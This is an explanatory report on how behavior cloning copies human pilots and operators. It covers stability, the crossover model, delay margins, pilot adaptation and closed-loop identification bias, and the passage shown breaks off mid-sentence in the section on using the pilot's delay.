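# What cloning human controllers reveals about failures of imitation learning in agents

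## How copying a human controller works and what can go wrong

Behavior cloning builds an automatic controller from recordings of a person at work. Someone flies an aircraft, balances a pole or guides a robot arm while a computer logs the states they encounter and the actions they take. A learning program then fits a rule that produces similar actions in similar states. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe behavior cloning as imitation by pure supervised learning, in which the learner has no contact with the expert or the environment once the recordings exist. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundation of today's large-scale robot control.

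Much of what a skilled operator does is correct small errors, including the operator's own. A program can match the recorded actions closely without learning to make these corrections, which is a long-standing weakness of the method.

### The closed loop

In this report, a human controller is a person who steers a system by continuously watching its state and acting on it. The term includes pilots but not air traffic controllers. Engineers call the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a crane or a robot arm, the plant. The person and the plant form a closed loop because each action changes the state, and the new state affects the next action. In open-loop control, the state does not affect the next action. For example, a washing machine might run for forty minutes regardless of the condition of the clothes.

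Most plants need the loop because they do not stay in the desired state on their own. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a survey for NATO's aerospace research group, McRuer and Krendel (1974) examined a handful of idealized vehicles. In all but the simplest, the output kept changing, or stayed away from zero, after the operator stopped acting. Disturbances such as gusts, bumps and slips of the hand also move the state in ways the controller did not intend. The controller notices a deviation from the desired state and acts against it. The strength of the action per unit of deviation is the controller's gain. A driver who turns the wheel two degrees for every degree of heading error has twice the gain of a driver who turns it one.

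A loop is stable when the effects of a disturbance die away. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely by comparing two runs of the same system that start in different states and receive slightly different inputs. The system is stable if, for some ρ smaller than 1, the gap between the runs after t steps stays below a fixed constant times ρ^t times the starting gap, plus a contribution from each difference in the inputs that fades at the same rate. The stabilizing strategy is whatever part of the controller's behavior shrinks deviations in this way.

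### An example with one number

Let x be a deviation, say the error in a car's heading, and let u be the controller's action. At each step the action adds to the deviation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

With no action, x stays where it is. McRuer and Krendel treat heading control in driving as roughly this kind of plant, where the control sets a rate of change. If a human acts with u = −0.5x, the gain is 0.5 and any deviation halves at each step, going from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on.

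A clone, the policy that behavior cloning produces, may have a different gain k. Its deviations then follow x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t). They die out if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so any gain between 0 and 2 stabilizes this plant. Three clones that each start from a deviation of 1 behave as follows.

| Clone's gain | Factor per step | x after 1 step | x after 5 steps | x after 20 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
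| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | inherits |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 | loses |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.61 | 6.73 | amplifies |

A clone inherits the stabilizing strategy if it shrinks deviations at about the human's rate. The gain need not match exactly. A gain of 0.45 leaves 55% of a deviation after one step, which for most purposes is as good as the human's 50%. A clone loses the strategy if deviations mostly persist. At a gain of 0.07, 93% of a deviation survives each step, so the clone takes almost ten steps to halve what the human halves in one, although the loop is still formally stable. A clone amplifies if it makes deviations grow. At a gain of 2.1, it overshoots, and each step reverses the deviation's sign and makes it 10% larger. A gain with the wrong sign also amplifies, because it pushes x further in the direction it has already deviated.

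A steady crosswind that shifts x by 0.01 at every step widens the gap between the first two clones. The human's loop and the faithful clone's both settle at an offset of 0.02, while the weak clone's settles at 0.14. Under the clone with gain 2.1, x never settles, and it has passed half a unit by step 50 and 65 units by step 100. Even without wind, a clone that misjudges every action by a constant 0.01 has the same effect on x, so its own prediction errors are disturbances that it must then correct.

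The outcome of a given gain also depends on the plant. If the car is replaced with something that tips over by itself, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the human's gain of 0.5 still works, leaving 70% of a deviation after each step. The clone with gain 0.07, which had only lost the strategy on the first plant, now lets deviations grow by 13% a step and cannot keep the system upright. Delay can also make the loop unstable. On the original plant, a clone with the correct gain of 0.5 produces wider and wider swings if it responds to the deviation from three steps earlier. Inheriting, losing and amplifying therefore describe what happens to a deviation in the whole loop, which the gain alone determines only in the simplest case. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a clone is not guaranteed to keep a plant stable just because the expert does.

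### Why a close fit proves little

A program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. Behavior cloning looks like the same kind of problem while the program is training. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, describes the usual procedure: sample the recording into pairs of state and action, then treat the pairs as a set of examples and ignore their order in time. (Bratko had doubts about this, since an operator's decisions also depend on recent history and on the goal of the moment.)

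The resemblance ends when the clone takes the controls, because its actions now determine its next inputs. A slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly different from the one the human would have reached. The clone may act a little less accurately in that state, and as this repeats, its states can drift away from those in the recorded demonstrations it learned from, which is called distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the clone's error in predicting the expert's actions on demonstration runs from the gap between the clone's path and the expert's when the clone runs by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues use the term compounding error when this gap far exceeds the prediction error, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon, the number of steps for which the clone must act.

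In the one-number example, a clone with gain k mispredicts the human's action by |k − 0.5| times the size of x. If the human was skilled enough to keep x within 0.01 of zero, the clone with gain 0.07 is wrong by at most 0.0043 and the clone with gain 2.1 by at most 0.016, so both look like excellent fits. If a gust then sets x to 1, the errors become 0.43 and 1.6.

When a skilled operator keeps x close to zero, the operator's gain is hard to estimate, because recordings are never perfect. With perfect recordings, a single pair would be enough, since an action of −0.005 at a deviation of 0.01 means a gain of 0.5. Suppose instead that the logging equipment misreads each action by about 0.01, at random, and x is typically only 0.001 from zero. After 100 samples, the standard error of the fitted gain is about 1, so a gain of 0.07 is as plausible as 0.5, and even 2.1 is hard to rule out. If the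 operator had let x drift ten times as far, 100 samples would have given a standard error of 0.1.

More samples would eventually fix this for a straight-line rule, but not for a neural network, which need not be a straight line. For example, a clone could copy −0.5x perfectly for deviations up to 0.1 but never take an action larger than 0.05. If every demonstration stayed within 0.1, its prediction error would be zero, no matter how many more such demonstrations were added. From a deviation of 1, this clone needs 18 steps to get back within 0.1, while the human needs four.

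Park and Levine hypothesize that human demonstrations are very narrow. They scripted simulated robot demonstrators with this and other properties to see which known oddities of cloning would reappear. On two manipulation tasks, they reproduced one of these oddities: the clones' success rates generally held steady or rose during training while their prediction error on held-out demonstrations kept growing. The clone with the lowest held-out error did substantially worse than the final one, so held-out error was a poor basis for choosing a clone. Park and Levine have no firm explanation, and because their demonstrators were scripts, the result applies to human data only as far as the scripts resemble people.

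The arithmetic also points to a remedy, which is to move x away from zero during recording. In simulated balancing tasks, *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) adds random disturbances near the balance point, which force the expert controller to produce corrections there. Zhang and colleagues disturb the expert's actions on their way to the plant but record the actions the expert intended, and they mix these runs with undisturbed ones. Demonstrations that show a deviation and its correction are called recovery data.

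### Two reasons to copy a person

Engineers first copied human controllers as mathematical models. During the Second World War, the English electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners tracked targets with power-driven guns, and he published the analysis in 1947. As McRuer and Krendel recount, Tustin hoped to find a nearly linear law relating the gunner's movements to the aiming error, so that the existing theory of automatic servomechanisms would also cover manual control. MathWorks, which still includes Tustin's model in its simulation software, writes it as u(s)/e(s) = Kp(1 + Ts)e^(−τs)/s. The speed of the control movement is proportional to the error plus T times the error's rate of change, with a delay of τ seconds. Aircraft designers, who had long relied on trial and error, adopted such models to predict how pilot and aircraft would behave together. This was difficult because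 pilots change their methods to suit the aircraft, an adaptation that the crossover model of the 1960s later described with a simple rule. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) caution in *Manual Control Cybernetics* that these linear models are truly valid only under tightly controlled, stationary conditions. To be useful to designers, a model has to reproduce the pilot's delays and limits as well as the skill, because a model that flew better than the pilot would wrongly predict how the aircraft would behave with the pilot flying it.

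Donald Michie's circle in artificial intelligence wanted a copy that could do the human's job, and welcomed one that did it better. Bratko credits Michie with coining the phrase "behavioural cloning" in 1993 and says the work aimed to produce both a controller that performs reliably and a readable account of a skill that operators can demonstrate but cannot fully describe. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie returns to an argument that he and R. A. Chambers had made in 1969 about a pole-balancing program. People act inconsistently even in the same situation, and one slip can be fatal, but a program that always takes the action favored by the person's accumulated record averages out the slips. Michie's circle called this the clean-up effect and reported it again in 1992 in clones of simulator pilots. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), from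 the same circle, describes the basic clone as a set of rules from situations to actions, with no representation of goals, and warns that it can fail entirely in situations outside its training data.

Michie also describes a clone that corrected deviations better than the expert it copied and still failed. The task was to balance a pole on a cart while driving the cart back and forth across the middle of a track, and the score counted the crossings. A decision tree trained on the expert's runs kept the cart near the middle, as the expert had, and balanced the pole more consistently. But the expert's small errors, and the pushes that corrected them, had carried the cart across the middle. The clone made fewer of both, so it crossed less often and scored poorly, and Michie found it "exasperating" to watch.

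## Laboratory measurements of how pilots keep a vehicle stable

Judging whether a clone has kept a pilot's stabilizing strategy requires knowing that strategy. For one simple kind of task, engineers have measured it closely enough to write it as a short formula. They can use the formula to calculate how far a copy may differ from the pilot before the control loop becomes unstable.

### The tracking experiment

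In the standard experiment, a pilot watches a screen with a fixed reference line and a moving marker. The distance between them shows the error, which is how far a simulated vehicle is from its target position, and the pilot moves a stick to keep the error at zero. The target position keeps changing, but the screen shows only the error, so the pilot cannot tell whether the target or the vehicle has moved and can only react to errors as they appear. Engineers call this compensatory tracking. McRuer and Krendel illustrate it with runs by a professional flying instructor, who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. The recordings include the target, the error, the stick, the vehicle's output and the electrical activity of the muscles that moved the stick.

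The target's motion has to look random, because a pilot who spots a pattern will start to anticipate it. But the experimenter needs to know the motion exactly. A sum of sine waves meets both needs. McRuer, Graham and colleagues used ten sine waves in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965), a study for the US Air Force. The fastest waves were very small, which let the experimenters measure quick responses without making the target impossible to follow.

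Each wave completes a whole number of cycles during the run, which simplifies the analysis. A linear device responds to several inputs at once with the sum of its responses to each. If the pilot were linear, the stick would move only at the ten input frequencies, with each wave scaled by some factor and shifted by some lag. The experimenter reads off the factor and the lag at each frequency. Stick movement at any other frequency belongs to the remnant, the part of the pilot's output that a linear model does not explain.

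### Different strategies, the same loop

McRuer and Krendel begin with traces that can be read by eye. In one set of runs the plant was an integrator, meaning that the stick's position set the vehicle's rate of movement. The stick trace looked like the error trace, scaled up and delayed by 0.14 seconds. Apart from the delay, the instructor was pushing in proportion to the error, as in the one-number example of the previous section.

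When the experimenters switched to a double integrator, the strategy changed. Here the stick sets an acceleration, as in turning a spacecraft that has no damping. Pushing in proportion to the error fails on this plant, because by the time the error reaches zero the vehicle is moving fast and overshoots. The instructor instead responded to how fast the error was changing, about 0.43 seconds late. With a plain gain as the plant, where the vehicle's position simply follows the stick, the stick's position matched the accumulated error over time, 0.18 seconds late. (Those runs came from a different and relatively untrained person who was not a pilot.)

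In all three cases, pilot and plant together perform one integration. The integrator supplies it by itself, so the pilot adds none. The gain supplies none, so the person adds one. The double integrator supplies two, and by acting on the rate of change the pilot cancels one of them. This regularity is the crossover model:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) = ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp is the pilot's response to a sine wave of frequency ω, and Yc is the plant's. Frequencies are in radians per second, with about 6.3 radians to a full cycle. The symbol j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to track shifts in timing, and dividing by jω represents integration. The factor e^(−jωτ) is a pure delay of τ seconds, called the effective delay. The crossover frequency, ωc, is the frequency at which a wave passes through pilot and plant with its size unchanged. Pilot and plant together amplify slower waves, so the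 loop corrects them almost completely, but they shrink faster waves, so the loop corrects them little.

In the time domain, the same relation means that the vehicle moves toward the target at a speed equal to the crossover frequency, ωc, times the error τ seconds earlier, so ωc is the gain of the whole loop. If ωc is 4 and τ is 0.25, an error of one degree makes the vehicle move at four degrees per second a quarter of a second later.

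McRuer and Krendel reproduce fits to the 1965 measurements for a target that made large movements at frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second. With the integrator, the crossover frequency was 4.75 radians per second and the effective delay was 0.18 seconds. With the double integrator, they were 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, because people take longer to respond to a rate of change than to the error itself. McRuer and Krendel found results from different laboratories remarkably consistent. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) fits curves to the published crossover frequencies. For the same target, its curve for the plain gain gives about 5.5 radians per second.

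A lower crossover frequency means poorer tracking. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb from the model that the typical error is the target's typical movement times the ratio of the target's bandwidth to the crossover frequency, divided by the square root of three. This gives an error of about 30% of the target's typical movement with the integrator and 44% with the double integrator.

The product of pilot and plant is consistent across plants, but behavior cloning copies only the pilot's part, Yp, which is different for every plant. A clone that learned on the integrator to push in proportion to the error would be unstable on the double integrator at any gain, because two integrations plus any delay put too much lag in the loop. The habit a pilot learned on the plain gain would fail on the integrator for the same reason.

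### How much delay the loop can bear

Suppose a deviation swings back and forth as a sine wave. A correction helps if it opposes the deviation, but if it lags by half a cycle (180 degrees), in addition to the sign reversal that makes it a correction, it pushes in the same direction as the deviation. If it is also at least as large as the deviation, the swing sustains itself or grows. The test therefore applies at the crossover frequency, where the correction and the deviation are the same size.

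In the crossover model, the integration uses up 90 of the 180 degrees at every frequency. The delay uses up ωc times τ, which is in radians and needs multiplying by 57.3 to give degrees. The remainder is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωc × τ

The fits above give a margin of about 41 degrees for the integrator and 29 degrees for the double integrator. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put a pilot's typical delay at 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. In a hypothetical example, a pilot has a delay of 0.25 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second. Two copies of this pilot have exactly the right gain but run on slower hardware, where a camera, a network connection or a slow motor might add delay.

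| Controller | Total delay | Phase margin | Length of one swing | Size after one full swing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.25 s | 33° | 1.2 s | 22% | stabilizes |
| Copy with 0.10 s extra | 0.35 s | 10° | 1.4 s | 71% | stabilizes, but slowly |
| Copy with 0.15 s extra | 0.40 s | −2° | 1.6 s | 105% | amplifies |

The pilot halves a swing in about half a second. The first copy needs three seconds, and the second makes each swing about 5% larger than the one before. The limit is a total delay of 0.39 seconds. Nothing in the second copy's choice of actions is wrong, and a comparison of its actions with the pilot's, state by state, would show a perfect match. (The builders of early simulator clones dealt with the pilot's delay explicitly, using buffers described in a later section.)

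By the same arithmetic, a copy that responded with the pilot's gain after only 0.1 seconds would have a margin of 67 degrees and would settle with less oscillation than the pilot. A person who had to use the slow hardware could restore the original 33-degree margin by lowering the loop's gain from 4 to 2.5, though corrections would then be slower.

Pilots' stability margins also depend on how hard they are working. McRuer and Krendel report that when the target's motion contains faster components, pilots tense their muscles and respond sooner, cutting the delay by about 0.08 seconds for each additional radian per second of bandwidth. The margin shrinks as the target's motion slows, and they conclude that it averages about zero when the target is still. They could not measure this case directly, but they point out that small movements keep circulating in the loop whenever a pilot is actively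 in control, even without an outside disturbance. If they are right, a recording of calm flight shows a loop close to instability, and a clone of that pilot could tolerate very little extra delay.

### The remnant

The formula describes the part of the pilot's output that follows the input in a regular way. McRuer and Krendel considered possible sources of the rest, called the remnant. A pilot who sampled the error at fixed intervals, or whose response was strongly nonlinear, would produce remnant concentrated at particular frequencies. The measured remnant is instead spread smoothly across frequencies and grows in proportion to the error. They concluded that the pilot's gain or delay probably fluctuates at random, and they leaned toward the delay because reaction times vary in the same way.

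The remnant is larger when the pilot has to respond to a rate of change. At the lowest frequencies, its strength relative to the error is about nine times the usual level, according to approximate formulas. Some remnant is present even without any outside disturbance, and it keeps the loop in motion when the target is still.

A clone trained to predict the average action in each state will leave out most of the remnant, which is the clean-up effect that Michie's circle noticed. The remnant also pushes the vehicle away from the target, so the data include some examples of recovery. It can bias the fit, however, as the next section explains.

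Some of the control input that a linear model counts as remnant is deliberate technique. With a double integrator, pilots tend to move the stick in pulses, and the distribution of their stick positions has two peaks. In *Linking the Pilot Structural Model and Pilot Workload*, Bachelder, Hess and colleagues had four helicopter pilots use the thumbstick of a game controller to hold a simulated aircraft in place against a disturbance made of eleven sine waves. On the plants that were hardest to control, two of the pilots used pulses, each in a different way. One slammed the stick to its stop and let go, varying only the start and length of each pulse.

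Averaging is a poor way to copy a pilot like that. If, in what the clone records as the same state, the pilot holds the stick hard over half of the time and centers it the other half, the average is a stick held halfway, a position this pilot hardly ever used. The clone might still work on a plant that integrates twice, because steady pressure and rapid pulses may move the vehicle in much the same way, but its success would depend partly on the plant.

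Bachelder and colleagues could closely reproduce the pulses by assuming that the pilots kept a running total of the stick's position, apparently by feel, and compared it with a running total of the position they wanted. A clone that receives only the error on the screen receives neither total, so nothing in its input would explain why a pulse starts at one moment and stops at another.

### Correcting, following and anticipating

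Compensatory tracking is the lowest of three levels of control that Krendel and McRuer proposed in 1960. At the second level, pursuit, the pilot uses the target's own movement as well as the error. A pilot who can see where the target is going and knows how the vehicle responds can make the stick movement needed to follow it without waiting for an error. Ideally, this part of the pilot's behavior is the inverse of the vehicle's dynamics. The pilot also continues to correct errors caused by disturbances and miscalculations.

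At the third level, precognitive control, the pilot performs a practiced sequence of movements and for a while uses little or no feedback from the screen. McRuer and Krendel's examples from driving are braking smoothly for a red light and overtaking another car. They also describe skilled people tracking a single sine wave of up to about two cycles per second with almost no lag, which would be impossible if they waited for an error and reacted a fifth of a second later. In one demonstration, a person kept producing the wave after the display had gone blank, although the timing slipped.

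The display does not determine which level a pilot uses. Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno (1966), in *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays*, compared the two kinds of display using one subject and a range of plants. They warn that a pilot who can see both target and vehicle may still act only on the difference between them, and that a pilot who sees only the difference may work out how a predictable target moves and anticipate it. They explain that telling these behaviours apart requires frequency measurements as well as tracking scores.

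Demonstrations from a skilled operator on a familiar task are therefore likely to mix all three levels. The anticipatory parts contain few corrections, so a clone that reproduces them perfectly may have learned nothing about what to do if, for example, the car it is overtaking speeds up. McRuer and Krendel describe this danger for human drivers, who have to watch the road while overtaking so they can abandon the maneuver if necessary. If nothing goes wrong, a recording of the maneuver doesn't show that the driver was ready to abandon it.

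Wasicko and colleagues describe a hypothesis that pilots under stress fall back from pursuit to compensatory control. Mulder and colleagues also list stress among the reasons people merely react to errors even when they could anticipate. If stress has this effect, demonstrations from calm flights record a different strategy from the one the same pilot would use in an emergency.

### When the vehicle changes

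Pilots switched strategies between plants from one run to the next, after practice, but they also adjust during a run. When experimenters gradually changed a simulated vehicle from one configuration to another, pilots did about as well at each point of the transition as they did when the configuration stayed fixed at that point.

The simplest change is in the plant's gain, for example when an aircraft speeds up and its control surfaces become more effective. McRuer and Krendel give as a rule that pilots offset such a change with an opposite change in their own gain, which keeps the crossover frequency constant. A fixed policy cannot do this, so if it copied the pilot with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.25 seconds, a 57% increase in the plant's gain would be enough to make the loop unstable.

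In another experiment, called the critical task, the pilot controls an unstable plant, in which any uncorrected deviation grows exponentially. The experimenter keeps raising the growth rate until the pilot loses control, much like shortening a broom while someone balances it. The growth rate at failure measures the pilot's delay, τ, because a pilot who responds in proportion to the error cannot stabilize a plant whose growth rate exceeds 1/τ. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 5 per second. Laboratories have used the task to measure the effects of alcohol, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

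A fixed policy has a lower limit. In the usual version of the task, the stick becomes more powerful as the plant becomes less stable. A controller with a constant gain of twice the minimum needed would lose control when the instability reached a rate of about 3 per second. To reach 5 per second, a person has to lower the gain gradually toward the minimum as the task gets harder. A clone trained only on the early part of the run would learn a sound early strategy but not the later reductions in gain.

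In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lu found that people's performance and control behavior are most sensitive to changes in the plant near the crossover frequency. This fits the crossover model, since the dynamics near that frequency determine whether the loop is stable. By the same reasoning, a fixed policy, which cannot adapt, should tolerate changes at much lower or higher frequencies better than changes near crossover.

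Tohidi and Yildiz modeled mathematically how a pilot adapts. Their model pilot compares the vehicle's behavior with the crossover model's prediction and keeps adjusting its gains to reduce the difference. They proved that the difference goes to zero even when the plant is initially unknown, provided the delay is short enough. The procedure for adjusting the gains stays constant in this model, but behavior cloning from one plant would capture only the gains that the procedure settled on.

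### When the pilot's own corrections cause the trouble

Sometimes the human's strategy makes the control loop unstable. Tohidi and Yildiz describe pilot-induced oscillation as an undesired, sustained oscillation that comes from an abnormal coupling between pilot and aircraft. They also note that people tend to use a high gain in tasks that demand close attention, such as landing.

On June 8, 1959, the test pilot Scott Crossfield took the X-15 rocket plane on its first free flight, an unpowered glide after release from a B-52 bomber. He began the flare, in which the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown, and the nose started to pitch up and down. His corrections came too late and made the swings larger. He managed to land safely near the bottom of one of them.

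The horizontal tail, which controls pitch, could turn no faster than 15 degrees per second, and Crossfield's commands required it to turn faster. In an invented example with the same limit, the stick commands the tail to swing 10 degrees either way at 4 radians per second, which requires a peak speed of 40 degrees per second. The tail cannot keep up, so it moves at top speed in one direction until the command has turned back and passed it, then reverses. Its motion lags the command by about 54 degrees, equivalent to an extra delay of 0.23 seconds, which is more than the 0.15 seconds that was too much for the pilot in the table above.

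The rate limit also cuts the tail's movement by about half. That alone would make the loop more stable, but a pilot who sees too little response and pushes harder commands even faster movement, which increases the lag. The limit has no effect on small corrections. At 4 radians per second, for example, the tail can follow swings of up to 3.75 degrees without extra lag. Engineers later raised the X-15's limit to 25 degrees per second.

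A faithful clone of a pilot in this situation would reproduce the oscillation. It might still look excellent beforehand, because demonstrations from smooth flights would contain only small stick movements, for which the strategy works. A pilot who recognizes what is happening can at least ease off the stick, but a clone would not learn to do this unless the demonstrations included it.

### How far the measurements reach

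McRuer and Krendel reported that their subjects were highly motivated, well trained and fully attentive, and that the experimenters kept heat, noise and other disruptions away. The results therefore show roughly the best that pilots can do. In ordinary flight, pilots often ignore small deviations and act only when the deviation is larger than they are willing to accept. If this behavior is modeled as continuous control, the pilot's gain appears much lower.

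Mulder and colleagues, who work in the same tradition, go further and argue that the field can "model only the exception in manual control, and not the rule." Most real tasks offer some preview, as when drivers see the road ahead, but the compensatory display deliberately removes it. They also object that the method needs long recordings of fully trained people and averages over them, which hides learning and adaptation. No model of pursuit or preview control is yet as widely accepted as the crossover model. The delay calculation still applies wherever someone corrects errors by feedback, but the values of 4 radians per second and 0.25 seconds may not hold for a crane driver or a surgeon.

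The main rival, the optimal control model, assumes that a well-trained operator does the task about as well as human limits allow. The simulated pilot receives the display information with a delay and some noise, uses it to estimate the vehicle's state, and chooses the stick movements that minimize a weighted sum of squared error and squared control effort. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) mentions the model's use for tasks with several simultaneous loops, whereas the basic crossover model covers only one. Because the optimal control model represents what the pilot is trying to achieve, it can also be used to calculate a new strategy when the plant changes.

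Bachelder and colleagues complain that the engineer has to choose the model's many settings, including noise levels and weights that strongly affect the predicted pilot behavior, and that the result can be absurdly elaborate. In one case the model needed a sixth-order controller to describe a person steering a double integrator, while the crossover model needs only a gain, a delay and a response to the rate of change. The model also cannot represent pulsing. Mulder and colleagues add that experiments cannot validate a model with so many adjustable parameters. Very different assumptions about a pilot's aims and perception can reproduce the same stick movements, so a good fit does not establish what the pilot was trying to minimize.

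## What a pilot's recorded inputs do and do not reveal

The experimenters who measured the crossover model chose the target's movements, so they knew them exactly. Someone building a clone usually has only a log of what the operator saw and did. The gain estimated from such a log can be wrong no matter how long the log is, because the operator's own noise travels around the loop and returns as part of the input. This error is called closed-loop identification bias. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) uses the term for neural controllers that learn from data gathered while another controller keeps the plant stable.

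### How noise becomes input

Suppose a pilot's hand drifts to the right for half a second. The aircraft moves right and the pilot starts to correct, but the hand is still drifting, so the recorded correction is weaker than the pilot's rule calls for. After many such episodes, the log contains weak corrections whenever the aircraft is off to one side, and a program that fits actions to states underestimates the pilot's gain.

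The one-number example shows how large the effect can be. The human still has a gain of 0.5, but the action now includes noise n, the example's version of the remnant, and an outside disturbance d also moves the state:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) + n(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t) = 0.5x(t) + n(t) + d(t)

The noise has a step-to-step correlation of 0.8, so n(t) = 0.8n(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is a new random value at each step. The disturbance is also drawn anew at each step, independently of the noise.

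Let V be the variance of x, and let C be the average product of n(t) and x(t). A least-squares fit of u to x gives a slope of −0.5 + C/V, so the fitted gain is 0.5 − C/V, which equals the true gain of 0.5 only if C is zero.

We find C by writing x(t) as 0.5x(t−1) + n(t−1) + d(t−1), multiplying by n(t), and averaging. The fresh terms average to zero, leaving C = 0.8(0.5C + N), so C = 1.33N. Squaring the equation for x(t+1) and averaging gives V = 0.25V + N + C + D, so V = (2.33N + D)/0.75.

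With no disturbance, V is 3.11N and the fitted gain is 0.5 − 1.33/3.11 = 0.07. With a disturbance of ten times the noise variance, V rises to 16.4N and the fitted gain is 0.42. The same calculation for other cases gives these fitted gains, where the true gain is always 0.5:

| Step-to-step correlation of the noise | No disturbance | D = N | D = 10N | D = 100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
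| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

If the noise is white, meaning each step's noise is unrelated to the last, there is no bias. Otherwise the bias depends on how strong the disturbance is relative to the noise. A steady pilot in calm air has little noise but also almost no disturbance, so the fitted gain is just as wrong as a clumsy pilot's. Unlike the measurement errors in the first section, this bias does not shrink with more samples, which only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

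The clone in the first section that lost the stabilizing strategy had a gain of 0.07. The bias can't do worse than that in this example. Each action is the change in x minus the disturbance, so the fitted clone multiplies a deviation at each step by the correlation between successive recorded deviations. That correlation is 0.93 here and is always below 1, so the clone is stable on the plant that produced the recordings, though it may not be on one that is harder to stabilize.

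### Two pilots with the same recordings

One might hope that a cleverer method could separate the rule from the noise. Without a disturbance, it sometimes can't. Suppose pilot A has a gain of 0.5 and noise with a correlation of 0.8, while pilot B has a gain of 0.2 and noise with a correlation of 0.5. Eliminating n from the equations gives the same result for both:

x(t+1) = 1.3x(t) − 0.4x(t−1) + e(t)

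The two pilots' actions also match, because each action is the difference between successive states. No statistical test can distinguish the two logs, even if the analyst knows that the gain is constant and the noise fades at a steady rate. But if a gust sets x to 1, on average 3% of the deviation will remain after five steps under pilot A and 33% under pilot B.

A clone that receives the last two states fits the log best with u(t) = 0.3x(t) − 0.4x(t−1), because it can calculate the previous step's noise from those states and predict that 80% of it will persist. If a gust moves x from 0 to 1, the clone treats the gust as the pilot's noise and pushes x further from 0, to 1.3. The deviation doesn't fall below 1 until the fourth step.

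Prediction error does not reveal the two-state clone's flaw. In predicting the recorded actions, Pilot A's actual rule has an error variance of N, the fitted gain of 0.07 has 0.43N, and the two-state clone has 0.36N. The ranking would be the same on new recordings made in calm air, so testing on held-out demonstrations would favor the two-state clone even though it starts by pushing the wrong way.

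### A simulated pilot with a known rule

Researchers cannot easily check whether a fitting method recovers a real pilot's rule, because they have no independent knowledge of that rule. In *Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records*, Wingrove (1971) therefore began with a simulated pilot that had a known response G. The simulated pilot controlled a plant H that resembled the pitch control of a jet transport, and Wingrove added noise to the pilot's output. The pilot's delay and the noise's correlation time, which measures how long the noise takes to fade, were both 0.2 seconds.

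Wingrove tried three ways of recovering G from the error and the stick movement. The most restrictive, the parameter model, took the correct form of the equation as given and estimated only its coefficients. The orthogonal-filter method allowed any mixture of five standard filters. The impulse-response method assumed only that the pilot's output depends on the recent past and estimated the strength of that dependence at 20 points in time.

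With a moderate outside disturbance, all three estimates came close to the true response, and the parameter model matched it almost perfectly. When Wingrove removed the disturbance, the estimates drifted toward −1/H, the negative inverse of the plant, because the records then contain two relationships between error and stick movement. One is the pilot's response, which noise obscures. The other runs through the plant and is exact. The error equals −H times the stick movement (negative because error is the target's position minus the vehicle's), so the stick movement equals −1/H times the error. A fit that minimizes prediction error tends toward this exact relationship.

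Methods with more freedom showed more bias. The parameter model was consistently closest to the true response, and the impulse-response method was furthest from it, near the theoretical limit for a model whose only constraint is that it can't use future data. A neural network is more flexible than any of these methods, so on similar data it would probably resemble the impulse-response method more than the parameter model.

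The same problem arises in reverse when engineers try to identify a plant while a controller is running. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), when the noise is large relative to the signal, the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that methods ignoring the feedback can fail to identify the true system even with infinite data.

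Wingrove then applied the three methods to recordings of people. In one task, a subject held the pitch of a simulated transport against a disturbance made of eight sine waves. The methods agreed with each other and left about 14.5% of the subject's output unexplained. They also broadly agreed with a standard analysis that used the known disturbance.

In another task, a pilot flew in formation behind a lead aircraft with no significant outside disturbance, so nearly all the movement came from the pilot's own noise. The pilot responded to both roll angle and sideways position, but without a disturbance the roll angle completely determined the position. The two flexible methods therefore could not separate the responses and gave no solution. The parameter model did give a solution, which predicted that the aircraft would oscillate most at 0.5 and 1.75 radians per second, as it did in the recordings.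 Wingrove considered the result reasonable, but the check is weak, because the two-state clone above, with a little white noise added, would reproduce every statistic of pilot A's recordings despite having the wrong rule.

### Using the pilot's delay

The pilot's delay partly solves this problem. A pilot who needs 0.2 seconds to respond can't be reacting to anything in the last 0.2 seconds, so any link between the current stick position and the most recent error must come from the noise. Wingrove and Edwards (1968), in *Measurement of Pilot Describing Functions from Flight Test Data*, proposed shifting the error record by the length of the delay before fitting, and demonstrated the method on data from the Gemini X spacecraft.

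The shift works if the noise fades quickly. A flexible model can reconstruct the pilot's past noise from the past error, as the two-state clone did, but it now has to predict the noise one delay ahead. If the noise's correlation fades exponentially with time constant τn, then a fraction e^(−τ/τn) of it is still predictable after a delay of τ. With no outside disturbance, the flexible fit is

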